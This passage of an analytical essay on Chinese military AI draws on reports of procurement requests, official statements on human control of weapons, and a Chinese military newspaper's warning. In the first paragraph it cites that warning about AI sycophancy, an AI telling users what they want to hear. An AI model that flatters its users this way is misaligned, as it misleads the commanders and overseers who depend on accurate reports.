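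Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper has also called AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear a "severe threat". Lim writes that Xi Jinping's purges create a related danger, which the newspaper does not discuss, because they give officers a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. An AI system that uses their reports will repeat the exaggeration.

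These doubts have not stopped China from buying military AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul reviewed thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that it was seeking AI for every domain of warfare. In Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a defence ministry spokesman says that weapons must stay under human control. He was answering a question about American policy, so he may have been criticising Washington more than describing Chinese practice.

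These sources suggest that China badly wants military AI and that some of its specialists worry about the technology's reliability. They do not show how well China's weapons work or how thoroughly it tests them. American leaders therefore cannot assume that China gains an advantage by skipping tests, or that its specialists' doubts will slow it down.
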